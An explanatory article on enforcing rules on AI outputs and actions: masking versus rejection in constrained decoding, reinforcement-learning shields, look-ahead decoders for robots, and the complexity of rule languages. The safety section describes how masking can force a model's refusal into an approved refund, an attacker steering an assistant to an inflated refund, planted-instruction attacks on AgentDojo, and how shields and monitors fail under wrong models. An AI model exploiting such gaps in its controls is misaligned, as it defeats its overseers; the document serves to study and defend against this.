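Developers should therefore compare accuracy with and without the mask on the model they will use, and let the model reason before the constraint begins.

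### Methods in between

Several methods combine the reliability of masking with the output proportions of rejection. All of those in the table return only valid outputs, but some follow the conditional distribution more closely than others.

| Method | Distribution | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained adaptive rejection | Exact | Discarded drafts |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | Exact only in the limit | Many earlier outputs |
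| Token-level rejection with weighted drafts | Exact only in the limit | Several drafts in parallel |
| Markov chain | Exact only in the limit | Repeated rewriting |
| Trained proposal, then rejection | Approximate | Training, and some discarded drafts |
| Parser-based correction | Approximate | Brief training for each grammar |

**Constrained adaptive rejection.** CARS, the method of Parys and colleagues, is rejection sampling with a memory:

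1. The model writes a complete draft, at first without any constraint.
2. At each position in the draft, the checker identifies every next token that would make a valid output impossible. The software stores all of these invalid prefixes in a tree, including those the model did not choose.
3. If the draft is valid, the software releases it.
4. The software subtracts the probability of all stored prefixes from the model's distribution and rescales the rest, so that no later draft can begin with any of them.
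5. The model writes the next draft from this adjusted distribution.

To do step 4, the software keeps an upper bound on the future validity of each prefix in the tree. The bound starts at 1 and falls as the software discovers invalid continuations. In the 17-string example, suppose four drafts fail, beginning with 01, 001, 0001 and 00001 in that order:

| Invalid prefixes stored | Probability that the next draft begins with 0 | Acceptance rate |
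|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 53% |
| 01 | 1/3 | 71% |
| 01, 001 | 1/5 | 85% |
| 01, 001, 0001 | 1/9 | 94% |
| 01, 001, 0001, 00001 | 1/17 | 100% |

Even the earliest outputs follow the conditional distribution, because each valid string has the same probability of appearing at every stage and the software discards invalid strings.

How much this saves depends on the rule. On the SQL questions, CARS needed 1.11 drafts per query and plain rejection needed 2.06. For XML files used in software testing, CARS produced 100 valid files in 440 drafts, a rejection rate of 77%, while plain rejection did not reach 100 within 2,000 drafts. On some of these testing tasks, an older method that stores only observed failures still rejected over 99% of drafts after 1,000 samples, while CARS rejected between 70% and 95% after 100.

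CARS works poorly when violations occur late in a draft and have little in common. If the rule requires a particular word at position 20, each failed draft rules out only one of countless ways to reach that position. On one SQL testing task, CARS failed to produce 100 valid files within 2,000 drafts.

Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 with a method called ASAp. It keeps a similar tree but also masks while the model writes, so no draft fails. The masking biases the early outputs, and in the 17-string example the first one would be 00000 half the time. The bias disappears only as the tree fills up. In their experiment with SQLite test files, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than those from plain masking.

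**Token-level rejection with weights.** Redrawing single forbidden tokens gives the same distribution as masking, so it does not remove the distortion. To correct it, Lipkin and colleagues' method also estimates Z at each step from the number of forbidden tokens it draws and their probabilities. The model writes several drafts in parallel, and the software multiplies each draft's weight by the estimated Z at every step. The software occasionally drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high weights.

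In the 17-string example, a draft of 00000 ends with a weight of 1/16 and every other draft with a weight of 1. Half of all drafts are 00000, so their share of the total weight is 1/17 on average. With a finite number of drafts, the result is approximate. Compared with uncorrected token-level rejection, using five drafts raised accuracy from 78% to 90% on the JSON task and from 18% to 53% on a goal-inference task. Generation took almost three times as long on the JSON task.

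*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) improves the drafts themselves. It combines the rule's automaton with a simple statistical approximation of the language model to estimate which tokens lead to valid endings. As a result, the method needs far fewer drafts.

**Markov chains.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from one masked output and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the software keeps a prefix of the current output w, has the model rewrite the rest under the mask, and accepts the new version w′ with probability

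min(1, P(w′) × q(w | w′) / (P(w) × q(w′ | w)))

Here q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. The rule favours outputs with high probability under the model and corrects for outputs that masking proposes too often. The acceptance rate, which would be hard to compute, cancels out of the formula.

In the 17-string example, if the software rewrites the whole string at each step, the probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and to 7% after five, approaching the correct 5.9%. The distribution becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and for real grammars nobody can say in advance how many steps are enough.

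**Trained proposals followed by rejection.** Kim and colleagues' method, which rejects the failures of a trained copy of the model, only approximates the conditional distribution. They prove an identity that connects its speed and its accuracy. Let g be the ideal conditional distribution, a′ the trained copy, and g′ the copy's outputs after rejection. KL(g‖h) measures how far a distribution h is from g and is zero when they are equal. Then

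KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both the remaining distortion and the number of wasted drafts. If KL(g‖a′) is 0.1, for example, at least 90% of the copy's drafts pass.

Tuccio and colleagues also train the model in advance, but then use masking. They aim for useful outputs, not to preserve the original distribution. Their training improved masked outputs by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

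**Parser-based correction.** The newest of these methods, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates future validity from information the masking software already has. For each grammar, the model first writes 1,000 outputs without constraints. The software labels each one as valid or invalid and trains a small statistical model to predict that label from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, the software multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. It never restores a forbidden token, so the mask's guarantee still holds.

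On 14 small grammars with one seven-billion-parameter model, a simple version of the correction reduced the KL divergence from the conditional distribution to less than a quarter of masking's on average. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It may have been faster than masking because it avoided choices that lead to long, forced endings. The correction made results worse on two of the 14 grammars and one of four SQL queries.

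### Consequences for safety

Masking can turn a refusal into an approval. Suppose the shop permits two forms of reply: `{"refund": …}` with a whole number of pounds, and `{"refused": …}` with a reason. Somebody asks for a refund on another customer's order, and these are the model's possible replies, with invented probabilities:

| Reply | Without constraint | Rejection, unlimited tries | Masking |
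|---|---|---|---|
| `{"refund": "denied"}` (invalid) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| `{"refused": "not the account holder"}` | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| `{"refund": 80}` | 1% | 10% | 91% |

Without a constraint, the model denies the refund 99% of the time, but usually in the wrong format. The mask allows it to begin with `{"refund":` and then blocks the word "denied", so only a number can follow. Masking results in a refund in 91% of cases, and rejection in 10%. With a limit of five tries, the rejection figure falls to 4%, because 59% of requests end in the fallback.

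Rejection also makes it easier to apply the results of safety tests done on the unconstrained model. It multiplies the probability of every valid output by 1/a, where a is the fraction of drafts that pass. If 80% pass, no bad reply can become more than 1.25 times as likely as it was in the tests. Masking can exceed this limit. In the PyTorch example, it made `matrix_power` almost 290 times as likely, while rejection could have made it at most about five times as likely.

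Masking can also make safe outputs more likely than rejection does. If 00000 were the only safe string in the example, masking would return it half the time and rejection 5.9% of the time. Whether masking produces more or fewer safe outputs than rejection depends on where the grammar branches, which is unrelated to safety.

Rejection preserves the model's bad preferences along with the good ones. If an attacker has persuaded the assistant that the right refund is £800 rather than £80, the format check won't help because both amounts pass it, and the assistant will keep choosing £800 however often the software retries.

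Developers who use masking can still detect when it forces an unlikely continuation. In the refund example, Z falls to about 1% at the step where the mask blocks "denied". Lipkin and colleagues use low values of Z to shift computation to other drafts, but a shop could instead stop generation and send the request to a person. The software can also multiply the values of Z along each masked output. By averaging these products over many outputs for the same prompt, the shop can estimate the acceptance rate, which is how often the model would have complied without the mask, and it doesn't have to generate any invalid drafts to do so.

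## Shields: overriding unsafe actions before they are carried out

When a language model adds a token, the resulting text is certain, but when an agent opens a valve or steers a car, the result also depends on the outside world, which keeps changing even if the agent does nothing. Blocking a bad action at the last moment can be too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield therefore requires working out in advance which situations still allow the agent to follow the safety rule, however the world changes.

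### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, computed shields for reinforcement learning. Their method needs no information about the learning algorithm. It has five steps:

1. The developer writes the rule as a safety automaton, a machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when a violation occurs.
2. The developer writes a coarse model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action. The model contains no rewards or probabilities and may leave out most details, but it must cover everything the real environment can do that matters for the rule.
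3. Software combines the automaton and the model into a game, whose states record the state of both. In each turn, the environment supplies any observation that the model allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton enters its error state.
4. Software computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. It starts with every state that is not an error. It then removes each state in which some observation would leave the agent with no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove.
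5. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside W.

In symbols, let g be the current state of the game, l the latest observation, and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows if the agent takes action a. The allowed actions are then

{ a | δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

If the game starts inside W, every allowed action leads to another state in W, so the automaton never enters its error state. The shield also never runs out of allowed actions, because step 4 removed every state where that could happen. It forbids an action only if, in the model, the environment could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next.

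This test is stricter than the one in constrained decoding, where one valid continuation is enough because the model writes all the remaining tokens itself. A state belongs to W only if the agent has a safe response to everything the environment might do.

### A water tank with a slow valve

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learning agent operates the valve and tries to minimize heating energy. The agent isn't given information about how energy use depends on the water level, and the shield doesn't require it.

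In whole litres, the highest permitted level is 99. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out. Working backwards from the limit gives the highest level from which the agent can still be sure of preventing an overflow:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 (the valve is about to open) | 93 |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Once the valve closes, it has to stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres may drain in that time, leaving at least 1 litre.

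The complete game has 602 states, including one that represents all violations and one that represents all tank behavior the model rules out. Computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield that checked only one second ahead would fail. Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 96. Opening the valve raises the level to at most 98 after one second, so this shield would allow it. A second later, leaving the valve open could bring the level to 100, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The agent has no permitted action left, just as the language model could no longer reach the required total after refunding too little on the first item.

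The look-ahead also makes the shield interfere with some runs that would have turned out safe. At level 95, the shield forbids opening the valve even if people are drawing enough hot water to keep the level down, because it cannot distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones in time.

### Before or after the agent

A developer can place a shield before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. Both placements use the same winning region, so they give the same safety guarantee.

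A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, but this works only if the learning algorithm can restrict its choice to that list. A shield that instead replaces unsafe actions works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

A shield placed after the agent also needs a way to choose a replacement for an unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version uses an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each situation. In a refined version, the agent submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

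Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 47 earlier works by how they change the agent's actions:

- **Masking** lets the agent choose only among safe actions.
- **Replacement** substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute may be a random safe action or the output of a simple backup controller.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

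Suppose a car's policy picks 60 km/h with probability 0.6, 50 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.1, and 60 is unsafe. The resulting speeds depend on the method:

| Method | 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement with a random safe speed | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement with a backup that always picks 40 | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 90% | 10% |

For a fixed list of actions, masking uses the same formula as constrained decoding. Projection makes actions at the edge of the safe range more likely, while random replacement spreads the probability of the unsafe actions evenly over all the safe ones.

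When a shield replaces an action during training, it also affects what the agent learns. The software can credit the result to the action the agent proposed, the one the shield carried out, or both, and it can add a penalty for proposing an unsafe action. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. It found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones; otherwise, it settled on a worse route.

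### Early comparisons

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated control tasks. In the harder one, a small drone moving in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The team trained it with five learning algorithms, ten times each, and every shielded version kept the drone within its safe limits.

The table shows results for three of the algorithms after training, with no penalty for proposing unsafe actions. Rewards closer to zero are better. PPO appears twice because the team tested it once with a continuous range of actions and once with a fixed list.

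| Algorithm | Violation rate, no shield | Reward, no shield | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 94% | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list | 0% | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous | 95% | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement did best on average across all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues also found it the easiest to implement for continuous actions. But each method beat the other two for one algorithm in the table, and results for both versions of PPO varied widely between training runs. Masking was also at a disadvantage with continuous actions, because the team's version had to represent the safe actions as a simple box, which could exclude some of them. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the software with no solution to its optimisation problem.

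Shielding also raised the reward a great deal in two of the three rows. A drone that has lost control earns very little, and a shielded agent spends its training time in the region where good performance is possible. In the middle row, the unshielded agent learned to fly safely and did slightly better than the shielded one.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared shields that gave the agent a list of safe actions during training with shields that corrected the agent's actions after training. In the paper's cruise-control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The average cost was 6,912 for the car trained with a shield and 11,371 for the car given one afterward.

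This comparison changes both the shield's position and when the developer adds it. The car trained without a shield had learned a strategy that relied on actions the shield later blocked. A further test suggests that this reliance mattered more than the choice of replacement actions. When the team chose replacements to minimise cost, the cost fell by only 5% and the shield intervened 29% more often. Letting the agent's own preferences decide raised the cost by 1%. Developers should therefore train the agent with its shield in place if they can.

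### Shields that accept some risk

In many environments, no action is perfectly safe. A robot on a slippery floor might slide into a hazard whatever it does, so a shield that allowed only perfectly safe actions would block all of them. Probabilistic shields instead permit actions whose risk stays below a threshold.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TempestPy, a software library released in June 2026 that computes such shields and connects them to standard training tools. Here the model of the environment includes probabilities, and the risk of taking action a in state s is

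risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.01 and the available actions have risks of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.1, the shield allows only the first. If the risks are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.3, no action meets the threshold, so the shield falls back to the least unsafe one, with a risk of 0.05. A chatbot can refuse when it has no acceptable reply, but a robot that is already sliding has no neutral option, because standing still also carries a risk.

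The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of a whole run. The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield doesn't require this, so small risks add up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of immediate disaster and no lasting danger otherwise, each action passes a threshold of 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Long tasks therefore need a threshold much lower than the total risk the developer will accept.

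Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid where the agent can slip into lava. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and committed only a few violations. An agent without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

In another test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The model treated the opponent as an adversary that could make any possible move, and the threshold was zero, so risk could not add up over time. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably. Both environments are small, and the library cannot yet handle large ones because it stores every state of the model individually.

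### Wrong models and uncertain observations

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as modelled. If the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres per second, a valve that opens at level 93 may let in 9 litres before it can close, and the tank overflows.

A shield may stop protecting the agent altogether once the environment departs from the shield's model. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by solving a game, and they count any such departure as a win for the agent because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. After that, every action counts as winning, so the shield allows everything. A developer can use the departure as an alarm and switch to an emergency procedure. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a separate monitor checks whether the system's past behaviour still fits the model.

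Errors can also enter when software builds the model. Brorholt and colleagues studied systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air. Rigorously computing every possible movement of the ball took 41 hours. Their method instead simulates the ball from a grid of sample points and records where it ends up. This took 19 minutes at the same resolution but may miss some movements. On a coarser grid with two sample points per dimension, the shield allowed an unsafe run. With four or more, they found no violation in a million test runs. They tested the shield with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might have avoided danger by itself.

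Sensors are another source of error. The water-tank shield needs the true level, but a gauge may be off by up to 2 litres. The shield must therefore allow for every level consistent with the reading, by forbidding opening the valve when the gauge shows more than 91 and keeping it open until the gauge shows 6. This works only if the developer knows the maximum error. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system needs a verified perception module, which is far harder to provide for a camera and an image-recognition model than for a gauge.

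### Over-caution and getting stuck

Wider safety margins make a shield more restrictive. In the bouncing-ball example, the rigorous method with a slightly coarser time step classified even the starting position as unsafe, so it produced no usable shield. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever. The shield permits this because it enforces the safety property of never crashing but not the liveness property of arriving.

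An agent can also get stuck while trying to make progress. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that shields which intervene only at the last moment can make an agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Suppose a robot learned a route through a doorway that has since become unsafe. The robot proposes to go forward, and the shield moves it back a step instead. The robot's policy has not changed, so it proposes to go forward again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely without a safety violation.

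Projection tends to put the agent at the edge of the safe range, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with almost no safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the safe range.

Jin and colleagues' shield intervenes earlier. It checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next several steps. If not, the software simulates many short sequences of moves with the shield active and uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of how good each action is. The robot then follows the updated estimates, so it can turn towards another door before it reaches the blocked one. An ordinary shield still checks each action, which preserves the safety guarantee. In small grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the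 best path.

### Agents that rely on their shields

An agent that trains with a shield may be unsafe without it. If the shield replaces every unsafe action and the agent still gets the normal reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing such actions. If the shield instead gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, the agent never tries the forbidden ones and so never learns that they are bad. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a shield that corrects actions must stay on after training, even if the agent was penalized for proposing unsafe ones.

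Krasowski and colleagues measured how often the shield still had to correct the trained drone. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the result depended heavily on how the software had recorded the replaced actions:

| What the agent learned from | Steps the shield corrected after training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The action the shield carried out | 86% | −0.43 |
| Its own proposal, no penalty | 23% | −0.39 |
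| Its own proposal, with a penalty if unsafe | 10% | −0.28 |

If the shield corrects 86% of an agent's steps, the agent has hardly learned to fly. PPO assumes that its training data come from its own current policy, and actions picked by the shield violate this assumption. TD3 can learn from actions it did not choose, and with TD3 the order was reversed. The shield corrected 7% of steps when the agent learned from the executed action, and 13% when it learned from its own proposals with a penalty.

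The correction rate is useful to monitor in any shielded system. A high rate means safety depends almost entirely on the shield, so an error in its model or sensors is more likely to cause harm. The shield is still needed when the rate is low, because an agent may propose unsafe actions only in rare situations that the tests did not include.

### Looking ahead with robot foundation models

Nobody can write out a complete game for a robot that tidies unfamiliar homes. Such robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's next movement. Like language models, they assign a probability to each possible next action, so software can intervene in the choice of action without retraining the model.

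Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, published an approach in October 2026 that they call feasible-future decoding. They start from the observation that a movement can be harmless in itself and still leave the robot unable to finish its task safely. In its simplest form, their ideal rule gives each action a the probability

P*(a) ∝ P(a) × Z(a)

where P(a) is the model's own probability for the action and Z(a) is the probability that the robot, continuing under the same model, finishes the task safely. If the model gives "forward" a probability of 0.7 and "turn" 0.3, but the chances of finishing safely are 0.1 and 0.6, the weights are 0.07 and 0.18. The rule then picks "turn" 72% of the time.

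Z plays the same role as future validity in text generation, except that it also averages over what might happen in the environment. When Z is zero, this particular model will not finish safely, but another controller might. By contrast, no agent can be sure of staying safe from a state outside the winning region W.

Computing Z exactly would mean simulating a huge number of futures, so the team built an approximation called VICS-G:

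1. The model draws its next action as usual.
2. The software checks for warning signs, for example that the action repeats one that has just failed or led to a collision. If it finds none, the robot carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the software collects the model's 12 most probable actions along with the one already drawn. It discards those that the model considers much less likely than its favourite and those that fail simple checks for safety and progress.
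4. It scores each remaining action by adding up the model's log-probability, an estimate of the immediate risk, and a term for future prospects based on recent events.
5. The robot carries out the action with the best score if it passes a final check, and otherwise the original one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up, finding, and fetching an object. They used two versions of the robot's model, one trained mainly for success and one also trained for safety. They compared VICS-G with an adapted version of RCD, an earlier decoder that considers only the safety of the next movement. The "cost" metric measures unsafe events such as collisions.

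| Task and model | Success: no decoder | RCD | VICS-G | Cost: no decoder | RCD | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89% | 78% | 89% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 93% | 85% | 93% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find, standard | 78% | 68% | 76% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85% | 82% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, standard | 49% | 31% | 51% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
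| Fetch, safety-trained | 57% | 37% | 56% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

RCD had the lowest cost in every row, but it completed fewer tasks, and its cost was low partly because some episodes ended early. In one search for an apple, RCD stopped at a cost of 3 without finding it, while VICS-G found it at a cost of 11. Without a decoder, the robot failed to find it and incurred a cost of 23. VICS-G reduced the cost by between 2% and 58% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's.

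Only part of this improvement comes from looking ahead. The full version had a lower cost in four of the six settings than a version that lacked only the term for future prospects, but when the standard model searched for objects, including the term lowered success by three points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from detecting that an action has just failed and trying another.

Another version, VICS-R, tests look-ahead more directly. At one early point in an episode, it simulates four futures for each of up to three actions and picks the action that most often leads to completion without any safety cost. On the fetching task with the safety-trained model, the share of episodes that succeeded without a violation rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, a difference of only four episodes out of 172, which could be due to chance.

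VICS-G gives no guarantee for any single run. It estimates prospects using rules of thumb, and if the model proposes a dead end that triggers no warning, the software never checks the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

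## How rules are written, and what each mechanism must compute

Before software can enforce a rule, somebody has to write it in a language that the software can evaluate. That language affects how much computation each mechanism needs. For rules in some languages, a program can check finished outputs quickly, but no program can build an exact mask.

### Three questions

Let L be the set of allowed outputs. The mechanisms require answers to different questions about L:

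- **Rejection with retry:** Is the finished output y in L?
- **Constrained decoding:** Is the unfinished text a completable prefix, so that it can still become an allowed output?
- **Shielding:** Can the agent stay safe whatever the environment does? For every observation there must be a safe action, for every observation after that there must again be a safe action, and so on.

To check a finished output, the software evaluates a single text. To check a prefix, it has to find out whether any of possibly infinitely many continuations is good. To build a shield, it has to find a good response to everything the environment might do.

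Each question includes the one before it. A mask may allow the end symbol only if the text is already in L. If the environment never acts, a shield only has to establish that a safe continuation exists. For a given language, the later questions are therefore never easier, and they are often much harder.

### Easy to check at the end

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q", where p and q are primes of the same length. A program can easily check a finished sentence by testing that p and q are prime and that their product is m.

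Checking a prefix is much harder than checking a finished output. For example, after "The prime factors of 8633 are", the next digit can be 8, because 8633 = 89 × 97, but it cannot be 7. A program that could always tell which digits are possible could factor any such number one digit at a time. Nobody has published a practical way to do this for 600-digit numbers on ordinary computers. The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the sentence gave the factors first and the product last, the software could multiply the factors once the model had written them.

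For other rules, the prefix test is impossible. Suppose an output must consist of a computer program followed by a complete log of its run, ending when the program stops. A checker can verify a finished log by replaying it line by line. But if the model has written only the program, the text can be completed exactly when that program stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. A mask could still check each line of the log as the model writes it, but the log would never end if the program never stops.

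The limit on training that Kim and colleagues proved has the same source. It holds even if the trained model only has to produce the same set of valid outputs, whatever probabilities it assigns them.

### Patterns, grammars and types

Regular expressions are the simplest of the common specification languages. If the shop's order numbers consist of `#W` and seven digits, the expression `#W[0-9]{7}` describes them. All three mechanisms can enforce such a rule with little computation. To check a finished output, a finite automaton reads each character once. For masking, the software marks in advance every state from which a valid ending is reachable, so testing a prefix only requires looking up its state. For a shield, the software combines the automaton with the model of the environment, and solving the resulting game takes time proportional to its size.

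Preparing these tables can take longer than using them. Li, Rahili and Zhao found that when the pattern changed with every segment of a program, drawing tokens and testing them individually was more than three times as fast as preparing a table for each new pattern.

A regular expression cannot check that brackets match at every depth, because a finite automaton has only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free grammar can, because its rules may refer to themselves. Here is a simplified version of a grammar that Li, Rahili and Zhao use for expressions that produce text, where `..` joins two pieces:

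- An expression is one piece, or several pieces joined by `..`.
- A piece is a quoted string, or an expression in round brackets.

A parser for JSON or a typical programming language checks a finished output in time proportional to its length. For an arbitrary context-free grammar, standard methods take at most cubic time. Testing a prefix takes about as long, since a suitable parser stops at the first character that makes a valid text impossible. Shields rarely use grammars as rules, and solving a game that includes a stack can take exponential time.

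A grammar accepts `"Order " .. x` whatever `x` is, but a type system accepts it only if the program has declared `x` as text. A compiler can check this in a finished program. To check a prefix, the software must determine whether any expression of the required type can still follow, a problem called type inhabitation. Mündler and colleagues solve it by searching for chains of operations that lead to the required type.

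Li, Rahili and Zhao instead split the language into small grammars with gaps. Where the program needs a text value, the software fills the gap with the variables and functions that can supply one. If several kinds of code could come next, it runs a parser for each, so the computation grows with the number of parsers. Their scripting language requires types to appear before values, which keeps that number small.

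An exact check of partial programs is not always possible. In an expressive type system such as System F, a program can check a finished expression with full type annotations, but no program can decide in general whether an expression of a given type exists (type inhabitation). With rejection, the developer can run the compiler on the finished program. A gate can do the same with a script that an agent has written but not yet run.

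### Rules about the order of events

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of events. Its formulas combine ordinary logic with symbols for time. Here □ means "at every point", ◇ means "now or at some later point", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". Two examples are

□(read → ◆authenticate) and □(pay → ◇confirm)

According to the first formula, authentication must come before any reading of an order. The second requires a confirmation after every payment.

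Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, compare two tasks for linear temporal logic (LTL). Checking a finished trace takes time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula. Determining whether a prefix already guarantees that the formula will be satisfied or violated is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The second task is harder because a prefix is bad exactly when no continuation satisfies the formula, so the software has to test whether any continuation of the events so far could satisfy it.

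If a monitor treated the trace so far as finished, it would report a violation of the confirmation rule after every payment and withdraw it when the confirmation arrived. Bauer and colleagues therefore require that a monitor never change a definite verdict.

In practice, formulas tend to be short, and the software can translate each one into an automaton before the agent starts. The automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula, but processing each new event then takes only a lookup. Shields can require far more computation, because finding a winning strategy for an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this step by having the developer write the safety automaton directly.

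### Rules about customers, amounts and records

The LTL formula for authentication does not specify who authenticated or whose order the assistant read. First-order rules add variables for customers, orders and amounts, but they also make the prefix problem harder. For the first-order version of LTL that Bauer and colleagues study, checking a finished trace is PSPACE-complete, and the prefix problem is undecidable. Any verdict their monitor gives is correct, but it may not detect that a violation has become inevitable.

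A gate on a software agent can usually avoid this problem, because blocking an action is normally safe. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no outside effect, so a trace without a violation stays compliant if the gate blocks everything from then on. If the rule refers only to the past, the gate just has to check whether the proposed action breaks it, given the recorded history, which is the same check used for finished outputs. A shield for a water tank can't rely on blocking every action, because the water keeps moving.

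Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules of this kind in Datalog, a language originally developed for database queries. One of their rules is

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One rule blocks an action that sends something to an outsider if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced the action. Other rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels from each event to everything that depends on it. Datalog evaluation always terminates, in time polynomial in the number of recorded facts. In tests on customer-service tasks, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

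Masking can also enforce first-order rules if the software has access to the same records while the model writes. Kamath and colleagues translate rules into logical formulas and use a solver to check them as the model produces a tool call. A grammar generated separately for each request is enough to enforce a refund limit.

### Rules that depend on meaning

None of these languages can define "personal data" as a person would understand it. Developers can still use the term in a formal rule and use a classifier or language model to determine when it applies. Datalog allows this through calls to external functions. All three mechanisms can use such a model, but each check then requires running it at least once, and the rule is only as reliable as the model.

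Alternatively, a developer can replace the judgement with a rule about where information came from. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. When the appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent emails a colleague to reschedule and mentions the treatment. A judge might fail to recognise the event's title as sensitive. The paper's rule instead treats all details of an event, and anything derived from them, as private from anyone who isn't attending.

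The agent's software can check that rule exactly if every tool labels its data correctly. Tools often provide no labels, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring them and allowing the value "unsure", which can trigger a question to the user.

Rules about origin also block harmless messages. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted instructions, Palumbo and colleagues added such rules to a simpler defence that repeats the user's request. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

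### Can anything violate the rules?

Before the shop relies on a set of rules, it should check that they can block something. If no sequence of actions violates them, they probably contain a mistake, such as a misspelled tool name.

Ray proves that no program can perform this check for every rule set if the language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are very simple computers with two counters. Apart from a halt instruction, they have only two kinds of instruction:

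- Add one to a counter and go to a given instruction.
- If a counter is zero, go to one instruction. Otherwise, subtract one and go to another.

These machines can carry out any computation if the input is suitably encoded, so no program can decide in general whether one will halt. Ray turns each machine into a rule set. Each `tick` action by the agent advances the rule set's state by one instruction, and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. The agent can therefore violate the rules if and only if the machine halts.

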